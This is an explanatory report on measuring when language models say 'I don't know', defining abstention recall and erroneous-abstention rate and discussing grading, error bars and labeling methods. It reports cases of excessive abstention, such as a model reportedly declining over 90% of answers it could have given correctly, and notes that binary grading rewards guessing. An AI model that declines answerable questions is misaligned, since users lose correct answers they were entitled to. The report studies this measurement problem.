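# Measuring language-model abstention with abstention recall and erroneous-abstention rate

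## What is being measured when a model says "I don't know"?

A language model continues text, so when asked for a fact, it produces a continuation whether or not it learned that fact in training. Developers can train a model to abstain, which means replying without an answer, either with a special token such as [IDK] or with words such as "I don't know". This training can fail by leaving the model still answering questions it gets wrong, or by making it abstain on questions it would have answered correctly.

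Abstention recall is how often a model abstains on questions it would have answered incorrectly. The erroneous-abstention rate is how often it abstains on questions it would have answered correctly. A developer wants abstention recall to be high and the erroneous-abstention rate to be low. Both are hard to measure, mainly because nobody can observe the answer a model would have given if it had not abstained.

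### Completing a fact from memory

Both rates are measured on closed-book factual completion. A tester gives the model the beginning of a factual sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of", and the model has to finish it from memory, without documents or answer choices. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) uses the term "closed-book question answering" for the version with questions. When the model sees only the question, its score gives some indication of how much knowledge its parameters store.

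A model completing the Paris sentence can correctly write "France", write the wrong country, or abstain. *I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024), the paper that defined the two rates, uses this example. Abstaining prevents an error if the model would otherwise have written "Germany", but withholds a correct answer if it would have written "France". The reply looks the same in both cases, and only the answer it replaced determines whether abstaining was good or bad.

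Other evaluations sort replies the same way. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, uses a grading model to label each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Cortex* still used these labels in October 2026, and its grading prompt counts replies too vague to make any factual claim as "not attempted".

Cohen and colleagues drew their test items from three existing sets:

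- LAMA, from Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turns stored facts into fill-in-the-blank statements such as "Dante was born in" followed by a gap.
- TriviaQA, from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, holds about 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts, and came with evidence documents that a closed-book test leaves out.
- PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), has 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, about subjects that range from famous to obscure.

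LAMA items are already sentences with a gap. The other two sets consist of questions, so Cohen and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each one as a sentence to complete: "Where was Michael Jackson born?" became "Michael Jackson was born in". They checked their rewriting prompt by hand on 45 examples and found it good enough. However, Petroni and colleagues found that for some relations, models answered correctly more often with one phrasing of a fact than with another, so they treated their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. An awkward rewrite can therefore move a question from the group the model would have got right to the group it would have got wrong.

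A model can also answer correctly by guessing. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that models can sometimes guess a person's nationality from the name, and that when asked for a colour they often give the most common answer, red. A correct answer is therefore decent evidence, but not proof, that the model knows the fact. Abstention recall and erroneous-abstention rate both depend on correctness, which a tester can check, and do not measure knowledge itself.

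The choice of test set also determines how many chances a model has to abstain usefully. Before any abstention training, Mistral-7B, the largest model that Cohen and colleagues trained, completed 71.2% of one part of LAMA correctly but only 35.5% of PopQA. An "I don't know" would therefore have been useful on nearly two-thirds of the PopQA questions, compared with less than a third of the LAMA items.

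### Ignorance, refusal and questions with no answer

A model may decline to answer for reasons unrelated to missing facts. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention broadly as the refusal to answer a query and traces it to the query, the model's knowledge, and human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each.

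Their human-values example is a request for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door. A model that refuses may be able to write the tutorial. The refusal reflects a policy about what to help with, so a tester learns nothing from it about the model's memory. If a factual test includes such requests, the erroneous-abstention rate rises every time the model refuses one it could have answered, even when the developer wanted that refusal.

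The question "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is faulty because it lacks the detail needed to pick out one film. Knowing more about films wouldn't tell a model which one the user means, so the better reply is to ask.

The third example, "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?", is harder to classify because it asks about a book that does not exist. Itai and colleagues put it under model knowledge, since a model could not know about a fictional book. For the two rates, it fits better with the questions that have no answer, because no model could answer it correctly and so abstaining could never be an error. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on non-existent concepts of this kind and counts every reply other than an abstention as a hallucination, the usual term for a plausible falsehood from a model. This is sensible to measure, but if a test contained only such questions, a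 model that always abstained would score perfectly.

Abstention recall and the erroneous-abstention rate concern a narrower case, in which the question is harmless, the tester has the correct answer on file, and the only uncertainty is whether the model would produce it. *I-CALM* (2026) makes the same distinction between work on queries where abstaining is the correct behaviour and work on whether a model can recognise that it lacks a verifiable answer. Testers have to make this distinction when they choose questions, because the grading won't separate the two cases. The *Cortex* prompt, for example, gives the same label to replies that profess ignorance and replies that refuse.

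### What accuracy leaves out

The most common score for a factual test is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Suppose three hypothetical models are each given the same 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Correct share of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| B | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40% | 57% |
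| C | 40 | 5 | 55 | 40% | 89% |

The models have the same accuracy, but users would not find them equally reliable. Model A answers six in ten questions incorrectly, while users can trust most of what model C asserts. Accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the score.

Real models show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing a research paper of the same name, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy would put o4-mini two points ahead, but about 24% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with about 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

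*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that post, analyzes binary grading, where a correct answer earns one point and everything else, including "I don't know", earns zero. If the model's best guess has probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing has the higher expected score unless q is zero, when the two tie. The paper's formal version holds for any beliefs the test-taker has about the right answer. Because there are finitely many plausible replies and at least one must be correct, at least one has a positive probability of being correct, and giving that reply has a higher expected score than abstaining.

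Even a small chance of guessing correctly adds up over many questions. OpenAI's post gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a blind guess has a one in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about ten points and gives about 3,640 false answers, while a model that always abstains scores zero. If each wrong answer instead loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

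Binary grading is also the norm. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks used it. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate chat replies out of ten, and on their reading of its instructions, an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply containing factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four widely used tests, but adds that while blind guessing beats abstaining on multiple-choice questions, guessing on open-ended ones requires at least a faint signal about the answer to do so.

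Binary grading rewards guessing as a matter of arithmetic, but whether it *causes* actual models to guess depends on how developers use benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues argue that it does, and did so again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, May 2026). *The Missing "I Don't Know"* distinguishes two ways this could happen. Developers may choose which model to release by its benchmark scores, or the training itself may reward only correct final answers, as happens when a developer trains on a benchmark's own mathematics problems. Changing how benchmarks score abstentions would affect which models developers release, but it would affect training only where a benchmark doubles as training data.

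### Where the two rates come in

Reporting correct, wrong and abstained responses separately, as SimpleQA does, fixes most of the problems caused by combining them in one score. But the three totals still don't show whether a model could have answered the questions it abstained on, which is the problem with model C.

Model C abstained on 55 of the 100 questions and got 40 right. Suppose that before its abstention training it would have got only those same 40 right. Then the training lost no correct answers, and the model abstains on 55 of the 60 questions it would have got wrong, which is excellent. If it would instead have got 60 right, including those 40, then 20 of its abstentions replaced correct answers, a third of those it would have given. Both cases produce the same counts of 40 right, 5 wrong and 55 abstentions, so the counts show how often the model abstained but not whether it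 abstained on the right questions.

Judging an abstention requires a stand-in for the answer the model withheld. Cohen and colleagues took theirs from the base model, as it was before any abstention training. This report calls a model used this way the reference model. A question counts as answerable if the reference model gets it right. Abstention recall is the share of the reference model's wrong answers that the trained model replaces with an abstention, and the erroneous-abstention rate is the share of the reference model's correct answers that it replaces with an abstention. Their paper calls these "IDK recall" and "IDK error rate".

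In that paper, Cohen and colleagues used more familiar scores for their headline results and the two rates for their ablations, the runs in which they varied or removed parts of their training method to see what each part contributed. Every one of those runs started from the same Mistral-7B, so the base model was a natural baseline. The definition is harder to apply when the models being compared have different starting points.

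*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) had measured abstention this way a year earlier. It proposed a "prudence score" and an "over-conservativeness score", which also compare a model's replies before and after training. The over-conservativeness score is the same as the erroneous-abstention rate. The prudence score is close to abstention recall, except that it leaves out any question the model failed before training and answers correctly afterwards.

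## How are the two rates defined and computed?

Both rates come from a single table. A tester gives the same questions to the reference model and the tested model, notes whether the reference model was right, and classifies each of the tested model's replies as correct, wrong or an abstention. The grading rules can affect the results, but once the tester fixes them, every question falls into one of six cells. In the labels below, the first letter stands for the reference model (right or wrong) and the second for the tested model (correct, wrong or abstaining).

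| | Tested model correct | Tested model wrong | Tested model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | rc | rw | ra |
| Reference model wrong | wc | ww | wa |

Yang and colleagues used nine cells in an earlier version because their starting model could already say "I don't know". Six cells are enough when the reference model always answers. If a base model occasionally writes something like "unknown", the question goes in the bottom row, since Cohen and colleagues count an abstention as correct "if the base model does not predict the correct answer for an instance".

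Each rate uses one row of the table:

- Erroneous-abstention rate: E = ra / (rc + rw + ra)
- Abstention recall: A = wa / (wc + ww + wa)

The reference accuracy, p, is the top row's total divided by the number of questions. If a row is empty, its rate is undefined. Yang and colleagues fill it in with the best possible score, 1 for prudence and 0 for over-conservativeness, but leaving the entry blank is safer because their method credits a model for something nobody tested.

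### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a reference model completes 600 of 1,000 factual sentences correctly, and a developer then trains it to abstain. The table shows one invented example from each cell and the number of sentences in that cell.

| Sentence to complete | Reference model | Tested model | Cell | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of | France | France | rc | 510 |
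| The chemical symbol for tungsten is | W | Tu | rw | 30 |
| The capital of Australia is | Canberra | I don't know | ra | 60 |
| *Middlemarch* was written by | Jane Austen | George Eliot | wc | 20 |
| The longest river in France is the | Seine | Rhône | ww | 140 |
| The currency of Mongolia is the | yuan | I don't know | wa | 240 |

The reference model got all 600 questions of the first three kinds right, and the tested model abstains on 60 of them, so E = 60/600 = 10%. The reference model got the other 400 questions wrong, and the tested model abstains on 240 of them, so A = 240/400 = 60%.

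Here, "should abstain" is the positive class, so A is the true-positive rate and E is the false-positive rate. *I-CALM* does the same, treating the decision to abstain as a classifier for whether a forced answer would be wrong. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) and *Twin Worlds* (2026) reverse the labels. They make answerable questions the positive class, so a good abstention is a true negative and a needless one is a false negative. "Recall" in *Twin Worlds* is therefore the share of answerable questions that the model answers correctly, which is nearly the opposite of abstention recall.

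Even papers that share a convention use the same names for different things, so it helps to check the denominators before comparing their numbers. Wen and colleagues' denominator for "abstention recall" includes wrong answers to questions the model *should* answer. In the example, their formula gives 240/(30 + 140 + 240), or 58.5%. It leaves out the 20 questions in wc because their table has no cell for a correct answer where the model should have abstained. Itai and colleagues use "abstention rate" for the share of queries calling for abstention on which the model abstains, which is close to A. Most of the other papers use it for the share of all questions on which the model abstains.

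*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), which studies small models that answer from retrieved documents, uses a metric closely related to E called "False Abstention Cost". It counts abstentions only on questions that the same model answers correctly under a designated policy, so a model is not penalized for declining questions it couldn't answer anyway.

### Questions whose answers changed

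The rates count abstentions, so they don't capture cases where the tested model replaces the reference model's answer with a different one. In the example, this happened on 50 questions. The tested model got 30 wrong that the reference model got right (rw), and 20 right that the reference model got wrong (wc).

Wrong answers in the first group can increase sharply without changing either rate. If training had also damaged some of the model's knowledge, raising rw from 30 to 200 and lowering rc to 340, E would still be 60/600 and A would still be 240/400. But only 360 of the 700 answers given would be correct, or 51%, compared with 76% in the original example.

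Cases in this cell do occur in practice. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 incorrect replies from each of three trained models by hand. The base model had given the correct answer in 9% of these cases for Mistral-7B and 18.5% for Pythia-70M, which is about a hundredth of the size. These percentages are shares of the trained models' incorrect replies, so they don't measure what fraction of the base model's correct answers became wrong.

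The second group makes A look worse than it should. A model that learned the answers to 100 of the 400 questions and abstained on the other 300 would make no mistakes in that row, but its abstention recall would be 75%. The prudence score, which leaves such questions out, would be 100%.

Yang and colleagues deliberately left both groups unscored. New correct answers might mean that training helped the model use what it already knew, or that it learned new facts, and they set that question aside. New wrong answers might reflect forgetting, which they wanted to keep separate from dishonesty, so they tracked accuracy instead. That is reasonable, but accuracy shows only the net change, so the example's 30 losses and 20 gains would appear as a loss of 10. The two groups are easy to report directly as rw/(rc + rw + ra) and wc/(wc + ww + wa), which are both 5% here. Together with A, E, p and the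 number of questions, these rates let a reader reconstruct all six counts.

### What else follows from A, E and p

Several familiar scores are combinations of the two rates and the reference accuracy. The overall abstention rate weights each rate by the size of its row:

Abstention rate = pE + (1 − p)A

In the example this is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30, which matches the 300 abstentions. A higher score isn't necessarily better, because the score mixes good abstentions with bad ones, as *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) notes about its own version.

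The precision of abstentions is the share of them that replaced a wrong answer:

Abstention precision = (1 − p)A / [pE + (1 − p)A]

Abstention precision here is 0.24/0.30 = 80%. Unlike A and E, it depends directly on how hard the questions are. A hypothetical model with A = 60% and E = 10% would have an abstention precision of 71% on a test set with a reference accuracy of 71.2%, and 92% on one with a reference accuracy of 35.5%, even though it chooses when to abstain equally well on both. These reference accuracies are Mistral-7B's on one part of LAMA and on PopQA, respectively.

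A method can also have high precision while abstaining very rarely. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) trains a model to write an answer and then append a marker of doubt, so each reply shows both the answer and whether the model abstained. On SciQ, a set of science questions, its best method had a precision of 78.3% and expressed unnecessary doubt on only 3.7% of correct answers. R-Tuning, an earlier method, had a precision of 47.6% and doubted 44.4% of correct answers. But combined with the published accuracies, these figures imply that the new method flags only about 22% of its errors (its abstention recall), compared with about 74% for R-Tuning.

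If the tested model keeps the reference model's answer whenever it doesn't abstain, selective accuracy also follows:

Selective accuracy = p(1 − E) / [p(1 − E) + (1 − p)(1 − A)]

For the example, this gives 540/700, or 77.1%. The measured value is 530/700, or 75.7%. The difference of ten correct answers is the 30 losses minus the 20 gains. A mismatch between the formula and the measured value is therefore a sign that answers changed, but a match doesn't prove that none did, since losses and gains can cancel.

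Overall accuracy equals selective accuracy multiplied by coverage. *FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial knowledge, states this identity and reports an extreme case. When GPT-6-Astra was allowed to abstain on 1,800 multiple-choice questions, it abstained on 96.4% of them. It got 98.4% of its answers right, but its overall accuracy was 3.5%. When it had to answer the same questions, it got 53.8% right. If the option to abstain didn't otherwise change its choices, it withheld more than 90% of the answers it would have got right.

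### Combining several test sets

Most evaluations use more than one set of questions, and the two ways to combine the results can give very different rates. Pooling adds up each of the six counts across sets and then computes the rates from the totals. Averaging computes the rates for each set and then takes the mean of each rate across sets.

Suppose a model is tested on an easy set and a hard set of 1,000 questions each. It abstains on 10% of the easy set and 80% of the hard set, and within each set it picks the questions to skip at random.

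| | Easy set | Hard set | Pooled | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | |
| of which tested model abstains | 90 | 80 | 170 | |
| E | 10% | 80% | 17% | 45% |
| Reference model wrong | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | |
| of which tested model abstains | 10 | 720 | 730 | |
| A | 10% | 80% | 73% | 45% |

The pooled pair looks good and the averaged pair looks useless because pooling weights the sets differently for each rate. The hard set supplies 90% of the questions behind A, and the easy set supplies 90% of those behind E. Both results are valid. The model does abstain more where the reference model is weak, which would help a user who asked an even mixture of the two kinds of question. But it can't tell which obscure facts it knows, and only the separate columns show this. Testers should therefore report the per-set pairs first and explain how they calculated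 any combined figure.

Averaging rates can give a handful of replies as much weight as hundreds. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested a filter that withholds a model's answer unless its estimated chance of being right exceeds a threshold. On 2,000 TriviaQA questions, the filter released about 800 answers at the lower threshold, 23.0% of them wrong. At the higher threshold it released two, both correct. Averaging the two error rates would give 11.5%. Terven and colleagues instead divided total errors by total answers, which gives 23.0%. Averaging A or E has the same problem when one test set contributes only a few questions to a row.

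### Error bars for each rate

A test set is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, so another sample would have given somewhat different rates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion s measured on n questions, √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of s. For each of the two rates, n must be the number of questions in the relevant row. Abstention recall in the example is 60% on 400 questions, so its margin is about 4.8 points. Using all 1,000 questions as n would give a margin of 3.0 points, which understates the uncertainty.

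This formula is unreliable on small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true scores and found that, with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the interval is a single point. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that stays between 0 and 1, or a Bayesian interval. Either takes a line or two of code. In the example, the Wilson intervals are 55.1% to 64.7% for A and 7.8% to 12.7% for E.

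Even a large test set can leave few questions in one row. If the reference model gets 97% of 1,000 questions right, abstention recall is computed from only 30 questions, and an observed 60% has a Wilson interval from 42% to 75%. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) evaluated systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, using only ten unanswerable questions and 90 answerable ones. One system refused all ten unanswerable questions and 18 of the answerable ones. The Wilson interval is 72% to 100% for the first rate and 13% to 29% for the second. The simple formula would have given the first rate an interval of zero width at 100%.

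Related questions add further uncertainty. Question sets built from a database may include several questions about one person, and a model whose training data didn't cover that person is likely to fail on all of them. Miller recommends computing standard errors that treat each such group as a cluster, and found that on one reading test they were three times as large as standard errors that treat the questions as independent.

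### Comparing two models

Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to decide whether one model is better than another, because both models are usually tested on the same questions. Suppose a second trained model has an abstention recall of 64% on the same 400 questions, four points above the first. Treating the two results as independent gives a margin of error of 6.7 points on the difference, so the comparison looks inconclusive.

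Now suppose the models behave alike on 344 of the questions. Of the remaining 56, only the second model abstains on 36 and only the first abstains on 20. Only these 56 questions affect which model abstains more. Using the question-by-question differences, as Miller advises, reduces the margin of error to about 3.7 points, and the difference between the models is now just large enough to distinguish from zero.

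A paired bootstrap does the same job and extends to every quantity in this section:

1. For each question, keep one record with the reference model's result and both tested models' replies.
2. Draw 1,000 records at random from the 1,000, allowing repeats.
3. Rebuild both six-count tables and compute the differences in A and in E.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of each set of differences.

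Resampling whole records preserves the pairing and lets the row sizes vary, as they would with a new set of questions. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but it is convenient for abstention precision and selective accuracy, whose denominators depend on the model's behaviour. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow for small samples.

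*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that computes Wilson intervals and paired tests from a table with one row per question and model. To compare abstention recall, a tester would keep only the questions the reference model got wrong and enter 1 for an abstention and 0 for anything else.

### Training the model again

These intervals describe how one trained model would perform on new questions. They don't measure how much the results would change if a developer repeated the training with a different random seed, which changes, for example, the order of the data. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two sources of error and points out that retraining a model and testing it on the same questions can't reveal the error from sampling questions. If three seeds all give an abstention recall near 60% on the same 400 questions, the training is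 stable, but those questions may still be unusually easy or hard to judge.

Treating the three runs as 1,200 questions would be equally wrong, because it would cut the margin on A from 4.8 points to 2.8 even though the runs repeat the same questions. For this reason, Khoeurn and colleagues, who ran each system three times, gave a separate interval for each run.

Results can depend heavily on the training seed. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with several variants of reinforcement learning, using three seeds for each, and scored the results with a measure that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. One change to the training raised the score by 0.051 with the first seed, made almost no difference with the second, and lowered it by 0.020 with the third. Running only the first seed would have shown a clear gain. By contrast, a separately trained component that decided which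 answers to release beat the original filter by 0.016 to 0.020 with every seed.

Their bootstrap resampled seeds as well as questions, which is right when the claim is about a training method instead of one finished model. For A and E, this means reporting both rates for every seed, with intervals for question sampling, before giving any combined figure. But three seeds are very few to resample from, and Terven and colleagues caution that so few give limited information about variation between training runs.

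## Who decides that a question was answerable and that the model abstained?

Each question in the six-cell table needs one label for whether the reference model could answer it, which decides the row, and another for whether the tested model abstained. Test sets of closed-book facts supply neither label, so testers produce both themselves, using different methods that can give very different results. In an experiment described below, two methods of recognising an abstention gave abstention rates of 20% and 1% for the same model.

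### Four ways to call a question answerable

A tester can judge whether a question was answerable by checking what the base model answered before abstention training, or by making the tested model answer the questions it declined. The tester can also sample the base model many times and set a cut-off, or use a label that came with the benchmark. These methods can disagree about the first three cases below.

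| Case | Base model's answer | Forced answer | Repeated sampling, cut-off at half | Benchmark label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets the fact right in one try out of four | Either | Either | Usually unanswerable | Answerable |
| The base model knew the fact, and training erased it | Answerable | Unanswerable | Answerable | Answerable |
| The fact is public, but the model never learned it | Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Answerable |
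| The question is about an invented novel | Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Unanswerable |

### Using the base model's answer

Cohen and colleagues used the base model's answer to label each question as answerable or not. This takes one extra run, and the same labels work for every model trained from that base, so it is convenient for comparing training settings.

One answer is weak evidence of what a model knows, though. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the reference model got 600 right and the trained model abstained on 60 of those. Suppose 40 of the 600 correct answers were lucky guesses, and the trained model abstains on 24 of these, the same 60% as on the other questions it doesn't know. Leaving out the lucky guesses would give E = 36/560, or 6.4%, instead of 10%. Whether to leave them out is debatable. Users do lose a correct answer when the model abstains instead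 of guessing correctly, but if a developer reacts to the 10% by making the model less cautious, some of the answers this brings back will be guesses.

The base model's answers can also go out of date, because some of what the model knows may change during abstention training for reasons unrelated to abstention. Cohen and colleagues trained on a billion tokens from The Pile, a large public collection of text, so their models might have learned more facts. To check, they trained another copy of Mistral-7B on the same text with the ordinary loss and no [IDK] token. Its accuracy fell from 71.2% to 69.9% on one part of LAMA, rose from 45.8% to 48.0% on another, and changed by less than a percentage point on the other three test sets.

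This is good evidence that extra knowledge doesn't explain their results, but weaker evidence that the labels stayed correct, since lost and gained facts can cancel out. The copy trained with the ordinary loss would arguably make a better reference model than the base. It has seen the same text as the [IDK]-trained model, so any difference between the two comes from the abstention objective or from randomness in training.

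### Forcing an answer

Many models have no accessible "before" version. A company may offer only the finished model, so the tester has to find out from that model what it would have said. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, did this for 16 models with a two-pass procedure:

1. Give the model every question, with a prompt that lets it abstain. The prompt contains ten worked examples and asks for either a brief answer or the word "UNANSWERED". In the most cautious version, six of the ten examples show "UNANSWERED".
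2. Grade each reply as correct, incorrect or refused.
3. Ask the refused questions again. The second prompt has the same format, but tells the model always to give an answer.
4. Grade the new replies, counting any further refusal as incorrect.
5. Combine the passes, keeping the first grade where the model answered and the second grade where it refused.

The tester now knows whether the model refused each question and whether its answer, free or forced, was right. Pan and colleagues use the four resulting counts to calculate a single correlation, the Refusal Index. The same counts also give A and E when the tested model is used as its own reference.

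Forcing the trained model to answer can give different results from using the base model's answers. In the 1,000-question example, the trained model abstained on 60 questions the base model got right and 240 it got wrong. Suppose that, when forced to answer, the trained model gets 40 of the 60 right and 10 of the 240. Of its 300 abstentions, 50 now count as erroneous and 250 as justified. It also gave 530 correct and 170 wrong answers in the first pass, so E = 50/(50 + 530), or 8.6%, and A = 250/(250 + 170), or 59.5%.

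E fell mainly because the model can no longer produce 20 of the answers that the base model gave. If training erased those facts, the forced-answer label overstates how well the model abstains, because it counts abstaining on them as good behaviour even though training caused the ignorance. But the label describes the finished model more accurately, and that model would have given a user wrong answers to those 20 questions if it had not abstained.

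A second refusal causes a different problem, because grading it as incorrect makes the original abstention look justified. The models that refuse most persistently therefore benefit most, and one that refused every question twice would have an abstention recall of 100%. Pan and colleagues report that most models rarely refuse under the second prompt, but they warn that the procedure needs a model capable of following such instructions.

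With a base model that has an added [IDK] token, the tester can force an answer by blocking the token and taking the most probable alternative. Cohen and colleagues did this when they tested their models on summarization, because an [IDK] in the middle of a summary would have been useless. The same method would work as a forced-answer pass for labeling questions, though they didn't use it that way, and it leaves the prompt unchanged.

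Changing the prompt matters because the forced answer may not be the one the model withheld. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran a "never abstain" prompt on every question, including those the model had been willing to answer, which showed when answers differed between prompts. One of Moon's measures compares the questions a model declined with those it would have declined if it had followed its own estimate of whether each answer was true. On average, the models' actual choices lost about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than choices based on those estimates would have. Adjusting for answers that changed between prompts gave about 1 by one method and about 15 by another. All three figures use the same forced answers, so the uncertainty comes from how to match them with the original replies.

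### Sampling many times

Repeated sampling filters out some lucky guesses. The tester asks the reference model the same question, say, ten times with some randomness in its choice of words, and calls the question answerable if at least six replies are correct. If a model answers a question correctly one time in four, a single reply would make the question count as answerable 25% of the time, but at least six of ten replies would be correct only about 2% of the time.

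Sampling doesn't detect guesses that are the same every time. A model that infers a person's nationality from their name may give the same country in all ten replies, and if the country is right, the question counts as answerable even though the model guessed. Sampling measures how stable the model's answers are, which is related to knowledge but isn't the same thing.

The cut-off is also arbitrary. A question with four correct replies out of ten is answerable with a cut-off of three and unanswerable with a cut-off of six. Questions near the cut-off can change rows when the tester repeats the sampling. For example, a question whose true chance of a correct reply is one half will meet a cut-off of six out of ten about 38% of the time.

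Cohen and colleagues used a related idea as one of the baselines for their [IDK] method. They sampled several completions, grouped them by meaning, and let the model answer only if more than half fell into one group. This rule doesn't compare the completions with the correct answer, so a model that keeps repeating the same mistake is still allowed to answer. A tester labelling questions has the correct answers and should grade each sample against them.

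Repeated sampling can also show that a model abstains on the same question only some of the time. Pan and colleagues drew 100 replies per question to estimate how often a model refused each one, as a check on their main procedure, which needs less computation. If a model declines a question in 40 of 100 tries, a single run will record either an abstention or an answer, but it won't show how often the model declines.

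### Labels that come with the benchmark

Some benchmarks label each question in advance and use the same labels for every model. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain. They made some of these questions by copying mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question, which removes the information needed to answer it. They labeled a question about current events unanswerable if its answer had changed since the most recent date covered by the models' training data.

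Fixed labels take little effort and work well for questions that nobody could answer, but they work badly for factual recall, where the model may never have learned an answer that is publicly known. In the 1,000-question example, every sentence has a correct completion, so fixed labels would mark every question as answerable. All 300 abstentions would count as errors and E would be 30%, even though 240 of them replaced wrong answers. A would be undefined because no questions would be labeled unanswerable.

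A tester can fill the empty row with questions about invented entities. For example, each question about a real novel can be paired with one about an invented novel, worded the same except for the title, so that the wording doesn't reveal which novel is real. The questions about invented novels are then correctly labeled unanswerable, unless an invented title happens to belong to a real book. The questions about real novels still have the original problem, because a model may be right to say it doesn't know who wrote an obscure novel. Keeping only the real-novel questions that the reference model answers correctly would solve this, but the labels would then depend on the reference model instead of being fixed.

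Showing that a question has no answer can also be hard. Khoeurn and colleagues wrote a note for each of their ten unanswerable questions about Korean policy, describing how they had searched the reports for an answer. They caution that these notes don't prove the questions are unanswerable under every interpretation.

### How much the wording matters

All the methods that query a model depend on the prompt. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) tested six methods for finding out whether a model knows an answer. One uses the probability the model gives its answer, others ask the model how confident it is or whether it needs more information, and another trains a classifier on the model's internal activations. The researchers then changed the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect what a model knows, such as adding spaces or typos, reordering the answer options,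 or adding one simple worked example.

The probability method labeled questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, as "known" or "unknown" to Mistral-7B, once with the answer options in their original order and once with them shuffled. Of the questions labeled "unknown" in either case, only 28% were labeled "unknown" in both. The labels matched on 75% of *all* questions, but mostly because the method labeled most questions "known" both times. The 28% is more relevant to abstention recall, whose denominator is the number of unknown questions.

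Different methods disagreed even with the same prompt. One method added a "none of the above" option and took choosing it to mean that the model didn't know the answer, while another asked the model for a confidence score. For Mistral-7B, the two methods gave the same label to 54% of MMLU questions but only 7% of questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

These results don't transfer directly to A and E because Zhao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and methods that estimate knowledge without looking up the correct answer. Grading answers avoids disputes about how to read a model's confidence, but the prompt's wording still affects the labels. When the researchers added a worked example to Mistral-7B's prompt, the probability method's labels barely changed, but the model gave the same answer to only 68% of the questions that counted as known both times. When two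 answers to a multiple-choice question differ, at most one is correct, so labeling by correctness would have moved some of these questions to a different row.

A tester can measure this effect by giving the reference model two or three paraphrases of each question and reporting how many questions change rows. The tested model should get the same wording as the reference model, or the comparison will mix the effects of training and the prompt.

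### Recognising an abstention

After settling the rows, the tester has to decide which replies are abstentions. The simplest case is a special token such as [IDK], which a program can detect without judgement. However, only models trained to use the token produce it, and they may also abstain in words.

Cohen and colleagues found this in the 200 incorrect replies per model that they sorted by hand, 40 from each test set. The full breakdown has four groups:

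| Type of incorrect reply | Mistral-7B | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer as the base model | 68.5% | 59.5% | 52% |
| Wrong answer where the base model was correct | 9% | 13.5% | 18.5% |
| Different wrong answer from the base model's | 6.5% | 12.5% | 22% |
| Abstention in words, such as "unknown" or "mystery" | 16% | 14.5% | 7.5% |

A search for the token had missed some abstentions, which made up 16% of Mistral-7B's supposed errors. The effect on the rates is modest. The published precision and recall imply that the model's replies to about 14% of questions were counted as incorrect, averaged over the five sets. If 16% of these were abstentions, that would be about 2% of all questions. Counting them as abstentions would raise A by about four points if the base model had got all of those questions wrong, and would raise E slightly if it hadn't. The share of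 supposed errors that were abstentions was higher in the larger models, so searching only for the token may slightly understate how much abstention improves with model size.

Relying on the [IDK] token can also cause an answer to be counted as an abstention, because in longer replies the token may appear partway through text that does answer the question. A tester should therefore state whether the token counts anywhere in the reply or only where the answer should begin.

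### Phrase lists and judge models

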